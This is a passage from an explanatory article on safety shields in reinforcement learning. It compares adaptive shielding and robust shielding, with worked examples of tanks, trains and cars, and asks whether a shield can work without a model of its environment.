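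An agent could bias the result by taking many measurements and keeping only the most favourable one. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the component that decides which measurements to combine. They also forbid using the same measurement at more than one control step.

Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. This guarantee requires correct initial bounds and a *compatible* environment, which means that the real motion follows the equations for some values of the unknowns and the noise has the stated distribution. They illustrate the method with four case studies, including a train that learns to drive on a fixed circuit.

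The tank shows that this assumption is weaker than an exact model. Suppose its designer had assumed only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second. The opening limit would have started at 99 − 15 = 84 litres and risen to 89.7 once measurements had established that the inflow was at most 3.1 litres per second. The tank would not have overflowed, even though nobody knew the true inflow in advance.

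But the shield now depends more heavily on its sensors. If the flow meter always reads 1 litre too low, averaging removes the noise but not this error, and the limit approaches 93 litres, from which the tank can overflow. A shield that kept its limit at 84 litres would have stayed safe. The method also replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so if the train's brakes wear down, the shield keeps the bounds from when they were new. The designer would have to include such changes in the equations.

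### Sampling every transition

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, deals with unknown transition probabilities. Its method samples each action in each state many times and computes an interval for each probability. The shield then assumes that an opponent picks the worst probabilities within these intervals. Like the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, it lets the agent divide a budget of remaining risk.

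The car with unreliable brakes shows why intervals matter. Its brakes fail 10 percent of the time, so braking at distance 2 has a true risk of 1 percent. A designer who tests the brakes only ten times has a 35 percent chance of observing no failure at all. A shield that used the observed frequency would then treat the brakes as perfect. With intervals at 95 percent confidence, the results would be:

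| Tests | Failures observed | Interval for the failure rate | Worst-case risk of braking at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9–17.6% | 3.1% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 9.6–10.4% | 1.1% |

In a full model, the intervals must be wider than this because they all have to be correct at once. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, each interval may be wrong only once in 20,000 cases.

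The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With 95 percent confidence, the intervals contain the true values, and if they do, the risk of a violation over the whole run stays within the designer's limit. In the other 5 percent of cases, the method guarantees no limit on the risk.

Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the method also needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition. This brings back part of the original premise. Suppose a dangerous surge of water occurs in one of every 100,000 seconds. A designer who took 20,000 samples would have an 82 percent chance of missing it. If the list of transitions left out the surge, or the assumed minimum probability were 1 in 1,000, the shield could treat the surge as impossible.

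The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety requirement whenever the method could construct them. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Shields that relied on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the requirement with small and medium samples. As the samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that used the exact probabilities.

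Each safety evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A policy that broke the rule in 5 percent of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation almost half the time, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

Collecting the samples on a real system can also be dangerous. Testing what happens when a car holds its speed on the last cell before a cliff means driving it over the edge. The experiments therefore used a simulator, as most applications would have to. With a simulator, the designer doesn't have to write down the probabilities but must trust that the simulator has the right ones. The intervals account for a lack of samples, but not for errors in the simulator.

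### Can a shield do without a model?

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, preventing unsafe actions requires at least approximate knowledge of which actions are unsafe in which states. Dynamic shielding is consistent with this argument, because without prior knowledge it has to allow an action until the agent's experience provides a reason to forbid it.

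This argument shows that a shield needs a model, but not that an adequate one is available. The systems that most need shields may well be the ones whose surroundings are hardest to model, such as cars driving among pedestrians. Alshiekh and colleagues themselves note that in practice it is hard to obtain a model that is both faithful and precise.

Their best answer is that a shield needs only limits on what can happen, not a precise model. Such limits are often available for physical quantities such as water levels and braking distances, even when the rest of the system is too complicated to model. Adaptive shields strengthen this answer because they can start with generous limits and tighten them later.

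The answer is weaker when the limits would have to be very wide. If a designer assumed that any pedestrian might run into the road at any moment, the model would cover nearly everything pedestrians do, but the car could hardly drive down a busy street. A narrower assumption would let the car move but would leave out some real behaviour. So the harder the environment is to model, the more usefulness the designer must give up for a guarantee that holds in reality.

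None of the three newer methods removes this conflict, because each improves a description whose basic terms are already fixed. Dynamic shielding learns from a given set of labels, adaptive shielding estimates the unknowns in given equations, and robust shielding estimates transition probabilities between given states. If black ice lengthens a car's braking distance but nothing in the labels, equations or states can represent the ice, more data of the same kind will not reliably reveal the danger before the car has to brake.
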